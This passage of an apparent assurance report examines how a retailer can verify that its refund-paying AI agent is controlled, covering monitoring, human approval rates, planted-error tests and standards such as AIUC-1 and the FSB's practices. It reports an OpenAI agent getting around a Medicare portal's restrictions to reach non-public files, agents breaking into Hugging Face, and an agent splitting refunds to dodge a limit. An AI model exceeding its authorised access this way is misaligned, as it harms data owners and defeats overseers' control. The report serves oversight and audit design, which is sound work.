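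Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after relevant changes. The retailer's contract might require that the agent can reach the warehouse's records, that the payment system refuses a test request for $201, and that the named owner still works there. The prototype gave the expected answer in six scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote the scenarios themselves, so the result doesn't show how many real failures the prototype would catch. The retailer should also record the model's version with every run and require the vendor to announce changes. Otherwise, the model could change without the retailer knowing, and the conclusion that the agent is adequately controlled might no longer hold.

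### Monitoring between assessments

Nobody has settled how best to monitor a deployed AI system. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops for a NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They found agreement that monitoring after deployment is necessary, but they say best practices, validated methods and even common terms are at an early stage. The report collects expert views and published work, so it doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

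Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides consistent service, how well it works for people, whether it resists attack, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are. The retailer's daily comparison belongs mainly to the first category. It wouldn't detect an attacker who was still probing the agent without success, or customers who gave up because they couldn't understand the agent's emails.

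Two of the difficulties in the report apply directly to refunds. The first is detecting drift, a gradual change in how a system behaves or in the cases it receives. An error rate that rises from 0.3% to 0.6% over six months might never look alarming on any one day, so the retailer has to compare each month with the original test results as well as with the previous month. The second is logging across distributed infrastructure. Records of one refund are spread across the agent's log, the approval system, the payment processor and the warehouse. They are much easier to match if they all share an identifier, which the agent's log in Zhao's State D lacked.

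The report also lists how often to monitor as an open question. Without an accepted figure, the retailer can work one out from the loss it has agreed to tolerate. The agent pays about 13 small refunds an hour if they are spread evenly over the day. In the worst case, where it accepts every false return, it would reach the limit of 50 in just under four hours. A comparison every three hours could catch this in time if staff acted immediately.

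### How long before anyone notices?

Time to detection is the time between an unwanted action and someone responsible learning of it. A case involving OpenAI shows how long it can be. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files, according to the prime minister's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal Medicare information.

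According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it found the access in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. The review followed a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. Detection therefore took about eight weeks and notification nearly four more, 84 days in total.

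OpenAI found the access in August, so some record from June must still have existed, and the delay probably arose because nobody had examined the records, not because they hadn't been kept. In early July, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it knew of no unauthorised access in June. An assessor who relies on known incidents should therefore ask how long incidents usually take to be discovered. For example, if the retailer's agent refunds the wrong customer, the retailer may not find out until the customer who was owed the refund complains several weeks later, so a verdict on 1 April that relied on complaints would come too early.

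A fault can also do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If the retailer took eight weeks to find one, its worst-case loss would grow from about $60,000 for one day to about $3.4 million, spread over nearly 17,000 refunds.

The retailer can measure its time to detection by planting an exception. It could send an account it owns a refund that has no matching return, without warning the staff who make the daily comparison, and see how long they take to report it. AIUC suggests that records of real incidents include the time to detection and how the institution found out. OpenAI found the Medicare access through a review that followed a different incident, so without that incident detection might have taken even longer.

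## How can one tell whether human approval works as a control?

Each month, 500 of the retailer's refunds are large enough to need an employee's approval before they go out. A complete approval log would support the claim that all of them were approved, even if employees had clicked "approve" 500 times without reading anything.

An approval step can run every time without stopping anything. To find out whether it works, an assessor needs to know how often reviewers refuse the refunds they should refuse.

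### Why people approve too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research in settings such as aviation has found that this bias leads people to act on a system's bad advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. At the retailer, if the agent's summary didn't mention that a kettle never came back, an employee might miss it.

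Hsu and colleagues trace the concern to Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which analysed the role of the person who supervises an automated system. They summarise later research as showing that people who monitor a competent system become worse backups because they grow slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex, a problem usually called complacency. For example, the reviewers of a refund agent that is right 98% of the time get very little practice at finding mistakes.

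*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four that didn't find it gave experts tasks that fitted their work. The retailer's staff know the returns policy and may have to answer for mistakes, so they could do better than the average study participant.

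### Experiments on people supervising agents

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. An employee who reads the refund agent's summary without checking the warehouse's record takes much the same shortcut.

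Three larger experiments measured how often people refuse bad requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, an agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it filled, several steps earlier, with data the user had said not to share. Participants saw one of four screens, and those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

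Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action approved 40.3% of those seven. One of the seven, an unrequested call to an airport to confirm a flight, was harmless enough that 88% approved it. Without that call, the approval rate falls to about 32%.

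The third experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before running many commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

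| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% |

People refused the smallest share of bad requests where those requests were rarest. Tasks and participants also differed between the studies, so the table can't show that rarity was the cause, but it is a reason not to expect a 76% catch rate at a refund desk where one request in 50 is wrong. None of the participants had real money or their own work at stake, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also published its result to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated check.

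Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. OpenAI reports that an automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approved 99.1% of the actions sent to it, but this rate doesn't measure human approval.

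A high approval rate may simply mean the agent makes few mistakes. If 2% of the retailer's 500 large refunds a month are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 490 of them, or 98%. A reviewer who rejected ten refunds at random would also approve 98%, but would catch a wrong one only about once every five months.

The rate also leaves out actions that users have stopped reviewing. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Users who approve fewer actions may still be supervising the agent, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users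 approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks.

### Signs of real review

Hsu and colleagues would look at several indicators together. Each can mislead.

| Indicator | What would suggest real review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Difficult refunds take longer than simple ones. | An employee leaves a request open over lunch, or checked the order before opening it. |
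| Edits | Employees sometimes correct the amount. | They fix only the wording, or the screen doesn't allow edits. |
| Rejections | Employees refuse some refunds and give sound reasons. | A good agent gives them little to refuse. |
| Information on screen | The request shows the card, the amount and the consequence. | The employee doesn't read it. |
| Sampled reviews | A second person reaches the same decision from the same evidence. | The second person defers to the first. |

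Very short review times are the most informative, since nobody can compare a photograph, a receipt and a warehouse entry in two seconds. Longer times are harder to interpret. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, one group saw the user's instructions and a full log of events, took a median of 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5% of unsafe requests. Another group saw the same facts organised around the action's consequence, took a median of 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%. The group with the log spent part of the extra time working out what had happened.

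The difference between those two groups is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four more. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving people more information. But approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the consequence stated.

At the retailer, "Refund $300 to the original card" could look fine to an employee. The mistake is much easier to see if the screen also shows that this would bring refunds on the order to $650, when the customer paid $500. An assessor should therefore look at the screen employees use as well as the log.

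Sampled reviews come closest to measuring judgment, but a small sample may contain no errors. If ten of the 500 refunds are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 54% chance of including none of them. The retailer could sample extra cases from the fastest approvals, and should hide the original decision from the second reviewer.

### Planting errors

A more direct test is to plant mistakes for reviewers to catch. Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing, because it measures whether people have grown used to approving. A tester puts a wrong refund into the queue, such as $380 for goods that never came back, and makes it look like an ordinary request. If the employee approves it, software blocks the payment and the tester records a miss. The retailer should test that block before planting any refunds, and record the planted refunds separately so that nobody later mistakes them for real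 ones.

Suppose employees catch 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. If 2% of the 500 refunds that need approval each month are wrong, reviewers receive ten wrong refunds a month and miss about two on average, or between roughly one and three given the interval. The 2% has to be estimated separately, such as through a careful second review of past requests, because planted errors don't show how often the agent is wrong.

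A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60, so the retailer must also count the correct refunds that reviewers refuse.

The result depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. Suppose 45 of the 60 were obvious, such as a refund for ten times the price, and 15 were subtle, such as a convincing receipt for the wrong model of kettle. Employees might catch 43 of the obvious errors and five of the subtle ones, for the same total of 48. If the agent's real mistakes are mostly subtle, the relevant catch rate is 33%, and nearly seven of the ten wrong refunds get through. Copies of real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed would make better test cases, but the retailer can only copy the ones that someone later found.

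Planting errors also makes errors more common, which might make reviewers more alert. If the retailer planted 60 in one month, about one request in eight would be wrong instead of one in 50. Planting five a month would disturb the work much less, but the retailer would wait a year for its 60 results. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

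Hsu and colleagues also say that the tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse, but don't specify them. At a minimum, the retailer should probably tell staff that it plants errors, without saying when, and keep individual results out of pay and disciplinary decisions. This is fairer, and it also makes the test more reliable, because employees who could lose a bonus over one missed refund have a reason to warn each other about planted ones or to reject anything slightly unusual. If the catch rate is low, the retailer should look first at the workload and the approval screen.

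### Should reflexive approval change the autonomy tier?

If the retailer had employees approve all 10,000 refunds, its agent would be at tier T2. At three minutes each, the approvals would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time employees. If the retailer assigned only one person, approvals would have to average about a minute, and many would probably become automatic. Hsu and colleagues would then class the agent at T3, the tier for agents that work alone and ask for help when needed. This rule seems right because it would stop the retailer from claiming the benefit of a review that isn't happening.

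The rule is hard to apply in less extreme cases. Nobody has established whether an 80% catch rate shows that review is substantive, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need validation in the field. A retailer could also lengthen its logged review times without improving its reviews, by disabling the approval button for 20 seconds. Planted errors are harder to game this way, so they should count for more than review times.

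Assigning such an agent to T3 also poses a problem. The draft calls for tests of a T3 agent's handoff, including how long a person takes to gain competent control and what the agent does in the meantime. An agent built to ask for approval every time may never have learned to single out the difficult cases. If its reviewers approve by reflex, it has no working fallback. Status U (unprofiled) might describe the agent better until somebody tests a handoff.

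### Single approvals, batches and hard limits

Asking a person to approve every action uses up their attention on routine cases. An alternative is to have them approve limited batches. For example, an employee could receive 25 lists of 20 refunds each month instead of 500 separate requests. Each list would show the amount and card for every refund, along with a cap on the total. A list can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single requests, such as three refunds to the same card, but one careless click would release all 20 refunds.

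Some indirect evidence favors asking people to make larger, less frequent decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the difference doesn't show that they find more errors when they review plans. The experiments by Yan, by Anthropic, and by Hossain and colleagues all tested approval of single actions, so the retailer should test batch approval with planted errors before relying on it.

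Approving a batch of actions is also narrower than approving a whole type of action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The broader option covers actions the user hasn't seen yet, so it is more like changing the agent's limits than reviewing its actions.

Rules set in advance help only if they leave no decision for later. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered.

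A hard limit in the payment system works like a "never" rule, and it is as reliable after 50 requests as it was at the first. The retailer should use such limits for whatever software can check, including the card, the price paid and whether the warehouse has recorded a return. If these limits stopped six of the ten wrong refunds a month, reviewers who caught 80% of the other four would miss about one instead of two. Those four would probably be harder to spot, but reviewers would have more time for them if software handled the simple checks.

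Another model could also review requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, far more than the testers did. In an earlier evaluation, though, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

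## What do existing standards and certificates establish?

Suppose the retailer's bank asks for proof that the refund agent is under control. The retailer could send its test results, matched payment records and reviewers' catch rate, but the bank would probably prefer a certificate that takes a minute to read. To judge a certificate, the bank needs to know what the assessor examined (an organisation, a product or a deployment), which criteria and evidence the assessor used, and how long the conclusion holds.

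### General standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), also from 2023, is voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of control objectives for AI services, and runs STAR for AI, a programme in which providers report how they meet those objectives. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service provider's controls and isn't specific to AI.

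| Instrument | What somebody assesses | Criteria | Evidence | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | The standard's requirements | A certification body's audit | Three years, with yearly checks |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | A service provider's system | General criteria, which the provider meets with controls it chooses | An auditor's tests of those controls | A stated past period |
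| NIST AI RMF | Whatever the organisation decides to assess | Voluntary outcomes | Whatever the organisation collects | No set period |
| STAR for AI | A provider's AI service | The AI Controls Matrix | The provider's own answers at the first level, with outside certification at the second | Depends on the level |

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might find that the retailer assesses its AI risks every quarter, names an owner for each agent and investigates complaints. These findings could all be true even if the retailer's $200 limit resets at midnight. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 targets the management system and not the agent's behaviour. The certificate still has some value, because a firm that reviews every change is more likely to notice when an engineer raises the limit. But the bank can't infer from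 the certificate that the limit exists.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is much closer to what the bank needs, since the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period. But according to Zeltser, SOC 2's scope doesn't include the risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. A provider could still include a refund limit among the controls it uses to show that it processes payments correctly, so the bank should look for the limit in the auditor's list of tests. The bank should also check whose report it is reading, because if the retailer bought its agent from a vendor, the vendor's report covers the vendor's systems and not the retailer's payment system, where the $200 limit is.

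The NIST framework has no direct certification path, so a vendor that claims to be "aligned" with it is describing its own work. The first level of STAR for AI has a similar weakness because the provider fills in the questionnaire itself. Under Hsu and colleagues' evidence marks, those answers would count as attested rather than measured. The second level relies on certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so it shares that standard's limits.

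### Guidance written for agents

Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and version 1.5 in June. Organisations that follow it assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help end users act responsibly. The retailer could use it to find a missing control, such as a limit on what the agent's credentials can change, but would not get an assessor's conclusion by following it.

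NIST is working on security requirements, called overlays, that an assessor could test more directly. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, with separate ones for single agents and for systems of several agents. For example, the catalogue includes least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the access its task needs. An overlay for single agents could require that the refund agent's credential can't change orders, which would close one of the gaps in the retailer's design. But the overlays are about security, so they would do much less to prevent ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misreading a receipt.

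NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative supports the development of industry standards and of open protocols through which agents communicate, as well as research on agents' security and identity. A retailer can take part in the initiative, but it isn't itself a standard that the retailer could comply with.

### The FSB's 12 sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote its guidance for banks and other financial institutions, so it would apply to the retailer's bank rather than the retailer. FSB (2026) describes the draft as a menu of 12 practices. The Board published the draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July, and released the final report on 15 October.

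The first four practices concern the whole organisation, including the role of the board and senior management, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes as pivotal. The other eight cover an AI system from selection to retirement, including data, performance, human oversight, cyber risk and outside suppliers.

Agents were already common when the draft appeared. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported actively using agents, though 29% were only running pilots. The Board strengthened its recommendations on agents in the final version. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* attributes this to comments on the draft, growing interest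 among institutions, and agents' distinct risks and controls.

| Subject | June draft | October final report |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must approve | High-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds | Institutions should set clear triggers, based on risk, for when an agent must seek approval. |
| How much oversight | Agents pose a distinct challenge for human oversight. | More intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. |
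| Agents compared with staff | Firms could adapt their HR controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". | The Board dropped this idea and warned that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. |

The last change seems right. A new cashier who hears that the refund limit is $200 will usually understand that issuing three $200 refunds on one order gets around it, and could be fired for doing it. A firm that relied on the same instruction for an agent would be putting the limit in the prompt, where it is weakest.

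According to *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, the final version ties the intensity of oversight to a use's importance and risk, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. This supports treating such changes as possible reasons to reopen an earlier conclusion.

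The practices have no legal force. The FSB's consultation document, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that the Board's decisions are not binding. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the Board did not intend the practices as an international standard or a prescriptive approach. They may still matter a good deal, because the law firm Skadden expects them to influence how supervisors work (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

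The practices are too general for an assessor to use as criteria. A $200 threshold is a clear trigger for approval, and the retailer could argue that it reflects risk, but a retailer with a $2,000 threshold could argue the same. A trigger also determines only when the agent has to ask for approval, so the retailer could meet the practice even if an employee approved every request in two seconds.

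AIUC similarly judged the draft clear enough as a set of principles but said it needed examples of the evidence and decision records that institutions should keep. It also wanted a shared classification of incidents and near misses, covering the source of the failure, its consequence, how the institution detected it and which control limited the loss. At present, one bank could record a failure as an "error" while another records the same kind of failure as an "unauthorised action". A shared classification would let the bank compare its own agents' failures with those at other institutions.

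### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard, deals more specifically with agents' controls than the other instruments here. AIUC sent the Board the text of the 15 July 2026 release, which has 51 current requirements in six areas. Two more are still numbered in the text but marked as retired after mergers.

| Area | Current requirements | What one of them could mean for the refund agent |
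|---|---|---|
| A: Data and privacy | 8 | The agent can read only the orders it needs. |
| B: Security | 10 | The agent can't reach systems outside its authorised scope. |
| C: Safety | 12 | The agent doesn't give a customer medical advice about a burn. |
| D: Reliability | 4 | Software rejects payment requests that the agent has no authority to make. |
| E: Accountability | 15 | The retailer keeps logs that can explain what the agent did. |
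| F: Society | 2 | The agent won't help a customer plan a cyberattack. |

Under each requirement, the text lists controls that an organisation should have and controls that it may have. The "may" controls appear to be what AIUC calls supplemental controls, because AIUC uses that word for human approval of sensitive actions, which the text lists as a "may". Some whole requirements are also optional. AIUC's public registry has the full labels and the rules for deciding which requirements apply to a given system.

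This distinction matters for the retailer. The table compares its five controls with the closest text in AIUC-1.

| The retailer's control | Closest text in AIUC-1 | Expected or optional? |
|---|---|---|
| $200 limit on each order | Rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use (D003) | Expected |
| Refunds only to the original payment method | Checks on a tool call's parameters before it runs (D003) | Expected |
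| An employee's approval for anything larger | Human confirmation before high-risk actions (D003) | Optional |
| Daily comparison with returned goods | Regular evaluation and sampling of the agent's outputs (C008) | Optional |
| Suspension of the agent's credentials | A way for users to pause, stop or redirect the system (C009) | Optional |

A vendor could therefore hold the certificate for an agent that pays refunds under a cap without human approval. That may be reasonable, given how often people approve bad requests, but a bank that sees the certificate shouldn't assume that a person reviews large payments. AIUC-1 covers the ability to stop the agent slightly better than the table suggests, because it also calls for plans for security breaches and harmful outputs, which could include freezing the system, to use its own example.

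AIUC-1 would have helped with some of the gaps that OWASP's list exposed in the retailer's design. Its requirement on unauthorised actions (B006) calls for technical restrictions that confine an agent to its authorised scope, so an auditor should ask why the refund agent's credential can change orders. AIUC-1 is weaker on hostile changes to an outside tool, because it makes monitoring approved tool definitions for unauthorised changes optional.

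The gap in human review would mostly remain. An optional requirement (C007) covers alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person, and its optional controls include tracking response times and regularly reviewing whether the workflow is effective. C007 doesn't include planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Logs under AIUC-1

Under AIUC-1, organisations should log inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store the logs with suitable access controls and retention periods (E015). Recording the full chain of an agent's actions, including the parameters of each tool call and any approvals, is optional. For refunds, these parameters and approvals are the most important details, because they include the amount and the card.

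Making logs tamper-evident is optional as well. The text describes records that nobody can change after creation, in a sequence where gaps, omissions and reordering are detectable. But a refund that the agent's software never recorded would still be missing from such a log, and the requirements don't include an independent record, such as the payment processor's, that would reveal it.

### Evidence and quarterly tests

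The evidence behind an AIUC-1 certificate varies in strength. It can be a document, such as an acceptable-use policy, a configuration, such as the authorisation settings on a payment tool, or a measurement, such as an attempt to make an unauthorised payment. For the two requirements in the society area, the standard calls for no evidence beyond the model developer's own test results. Those results describe the model and would be the same for every company that uses it. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society areas, where documentation alone can satisfy a requirement.

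The tests are the part that sets AIUC-1 apart from a review of documents. Six requirements call for tests at least every three months:

- resistance to attacks such as prompt injection (B001)
- harmful outputs (C010)
- outputs outside the agent's scope (C011)
- other high-risk outputs that the organisation's own list of risks defines (C012)
- made-up information (D002)
- tool calls (D004)

The tool-call test matters most for refunds. It covers unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. A tester could request a $201 refund, try another customer's card, or ask for $80 three days in a row.

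A tester may or may not do the last of these, because the requirements don't prescribe test cases. They base the scope and method on the organisation's own list of risks, and they set no minimum number of runs and no pass mark. A report of "no unauthorised refunds" could rest on 20 attempts or 2,000, so the bank should ask how many runs there were.

Quarterly tests are also a poor way to find a short lapse. If engineers switch off the $200 limit for two days at some point in the year, and each of the four tests takes one day, the chance that any test falls within the lapse is about 2%:

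4 tests × 2 days / 365 days = 2.2%

During the yearly audit, an auditor might discover the lapse from the history of setting changes. But unlike a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the requirements don't specify a period over which the auditor must test each control.

### Who audits, tests and issues the certificate?

A company that wants the certificate hires an outside, AIUC-accredited auditor to assess its controls. AIUC runs the recurring technical tests itself, then reviews the auditor's assessment and issues the certificate, which depends on a new audit each year. According to Zeltser, the first accredited auditor was Schellman.

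Zeltser has two criticisms of this arrangement that affect what the certificate establishes. The first is that the vendor sets the scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows to include. The July requirements and controls still don't define it, although AIUC proposed a definition to the FSB that month. A vendor of refund software might submit the version that only recommends refunds, then sell the retailer the version that issues them.

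The second criticism is that AIUC-1 is called a standard on AIUC's own authority. AIUC accredits the auditors, and the vendor chooses among them. By contrast, accredited certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2. AIUC also has a financial interest in the outcome of the audit, because it sells insurance that the certificate makes available.

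Zeltser would still accept the report as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. He advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. He also suggests checking for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because it covers the management around the agent, while this certificate covers the agent itself.

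A buyer should also ask which release of AIUC-1 the auditor used, because the standard changes during the year. For example, an update in the first quarter of 2026 removed the two retired requirements. A certificate that lasts a year can remain valid after the text has changed, so two vendors with current certificates may have met slightly different requirements.

### A certified agent in an uncertified deployment

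AIUC told the FSB that certification ordinarily shows that something conforms to specified criteria, while deployment-specific assurance evaluates whether the controls for one defined use and environment are suitably designed and, where relevant, operating effectively. It asked the FSB to add that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that an institution has configured and controlled its own system appropriately.

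For example, suppose the refund agent's vendor earns the certificate with a cap on the agent's payment tool. The retailer buys the agent, connects it to its own payment system and sets the cap at $20,000 to avoid delays in December. The vendor's certificate is still accurate. Even a new audit of the retailer's own system might pass it, because transaction caps are expected under the requirement on tool calls, but the requirement doesn't set their level.

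The retailer could apply for a certificate for its own deployment. AIUC says the standard applies to identified agentic systems and takes the deployment context into account. Such a certificate would be much better evidence for the bank, but the retailer would still have to choose the limit and the floors itself.

Changes after the audit are another problem. Under AIUC-1, an organisation should define which changes need formal approval and name a person accountable for each (E004). One example it gives is a change of 10% in evaluation performance, in either direction. Suppose a new model raises the share of small refunds without a matching return from 0.3% to 0.6%. This meets the 10% threshold if performance is measured by the error rate, which doubles, but not if it is measured by accuracy, which falls only from 99.7% to 99.4%. The expected number of unmatched refunds rises from about 29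 a month to 57, which breaches the retailer's floor. The retailer should therefore define its triggers in terms of its floors as well as average performance.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is legally binding, but the relevant articles apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and notice substantial modifications. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard its output, and stop it.

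Both articles start with what the system makes possible. A log that the agent's own software writes could meet Article 12 and still omit a refund. Likewise, a stop button and a clear approval screen are good evidence that the design permits oversight, but the retailer would need a test such as planting errors to find out whether its employees catch mistakes.

These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing a consumer's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The refund agent would probably fall outside both groups, and under the retailer's claim it serves only US consumers.

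Standards bodies are preparing more detailed rules. ISO/IEC 24970 will cover logging by AI systems. prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, is meant to help providers show that they meet the Act. These standards would help assessors most if they specified who must write a record and how to detect a missing entry.

US banking guidance on model risk has a more basic gap. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The federal banking agencies issued this guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, in April 2026 to replace a long-standing version. Model risk is the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused, and banks have long used such guidance to decide how to validate a model and who should challenge it. A bank that runs its own refund agent can't use SR 26-2 as the criteria for judging it.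 The bank must still manage the agent's risks, but it has to decide for itself how much of the established model risk practice to apply.

### The auditor's three questions

For the refund agent, the instruments give very uneven answers to whether the controls are suitably designed, implemented and operating effectively.

| Instrument | Suitably designed? | Implemented? | Operating effectively? |
|---|---|---|---|
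| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not answered for the agent's limits, only for the management process around them | Not answered for the agent's limits | Not answered for the agent's limits |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Yes, if the report covers the retailer's payment system and includes the limit | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition, for the stated period |
| STAR for AI | Partly, from the provider's description of its controls | Weakly at the first level, because the provider answers for itself | No |
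| NIST AI RMF, Singapore's framework and the FSB's practices | They help the retailer or its bank to ask the question. | No | No |
| NIST's overlays for agents | They could supply criteria for the security controls. | No | No |
| AIUC-1, held by the vendor | Partly, for the vendor's configuration | Only for the vendor's configuration | No, for the retailer's deployment |
| AIUC-1, held by the retailer | Partly, because it expects a cap but doesn't judge the amount | Yes, for the controls in scope | Partly, through a yearly audit and quarterly tests |
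| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Probably not applicable to refunds | Probably not applicable | Probably not applicable |
| SR 26-2 | Not applicable, since it excludes agents | Not applicable | Not applicable |

SOC 2 has the strongest method for the third question, while AIUC-1 gives much more guidance on which of an agent's controls to examine. The retailer could combine them, because ISAE 3000 permits proprietary criteria. An assessor could take the requirement on tool calls from AIUC-1, add the $200 limit, the two floors and the payment processor's record, and test the deployment against the combined criteria for the whole of March, which would give the bank an answer about this deployment.

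## Who has to check the evidence for it to count?

Suppose the refund agent made 54 small refunds in March with no matching return, four more than its floor allows. The head of customer service, who owns the agent, should report that the claim has failed. She could instead decide that four of the parcels had probably reached the warehouse late, and report 50. She wouldn't have falsified any record, but she would have had a strong reason to prefer the lower count.

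An independent checker has less reason to settle doubts in the retailer's favour and is less likely to repeat an honest mistake by the system's engineers. An engineer who forgot that an order's running total should carry over past midnight would probably forget to test for that too.

### The usual order of checks

AIUC set out a common order of checks in its response to the FSB. The deployment's owner first has to show the controls, the tests and the remaining risk. A risk function that neither builds nor runs the agent then challenges the owner's risk rating, test plan and thresholds. Internal audit assesses whether the controls are suitably designed and, where relevant, operating effectively. An outside assessor comes last, if the company needs one.

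| Who checks | What they can see more easily than the others | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | How staff really use the agent, such as an employee who approves refunds on a phone | Faults in their own assumptions |
| The risk function | Whether the limit of 50 unmatched refunds is generous compared with the company's other limits | Workarounds that nobody wrote down |
| Internal audit | Whether the owner and the risk function did the checks they reported | Faults inside a vendor's systems |
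| An outside assessor | Failures at other companies, and sometimes evidence that a vendor won't show its customers | Anything the retailer doesn't mention |

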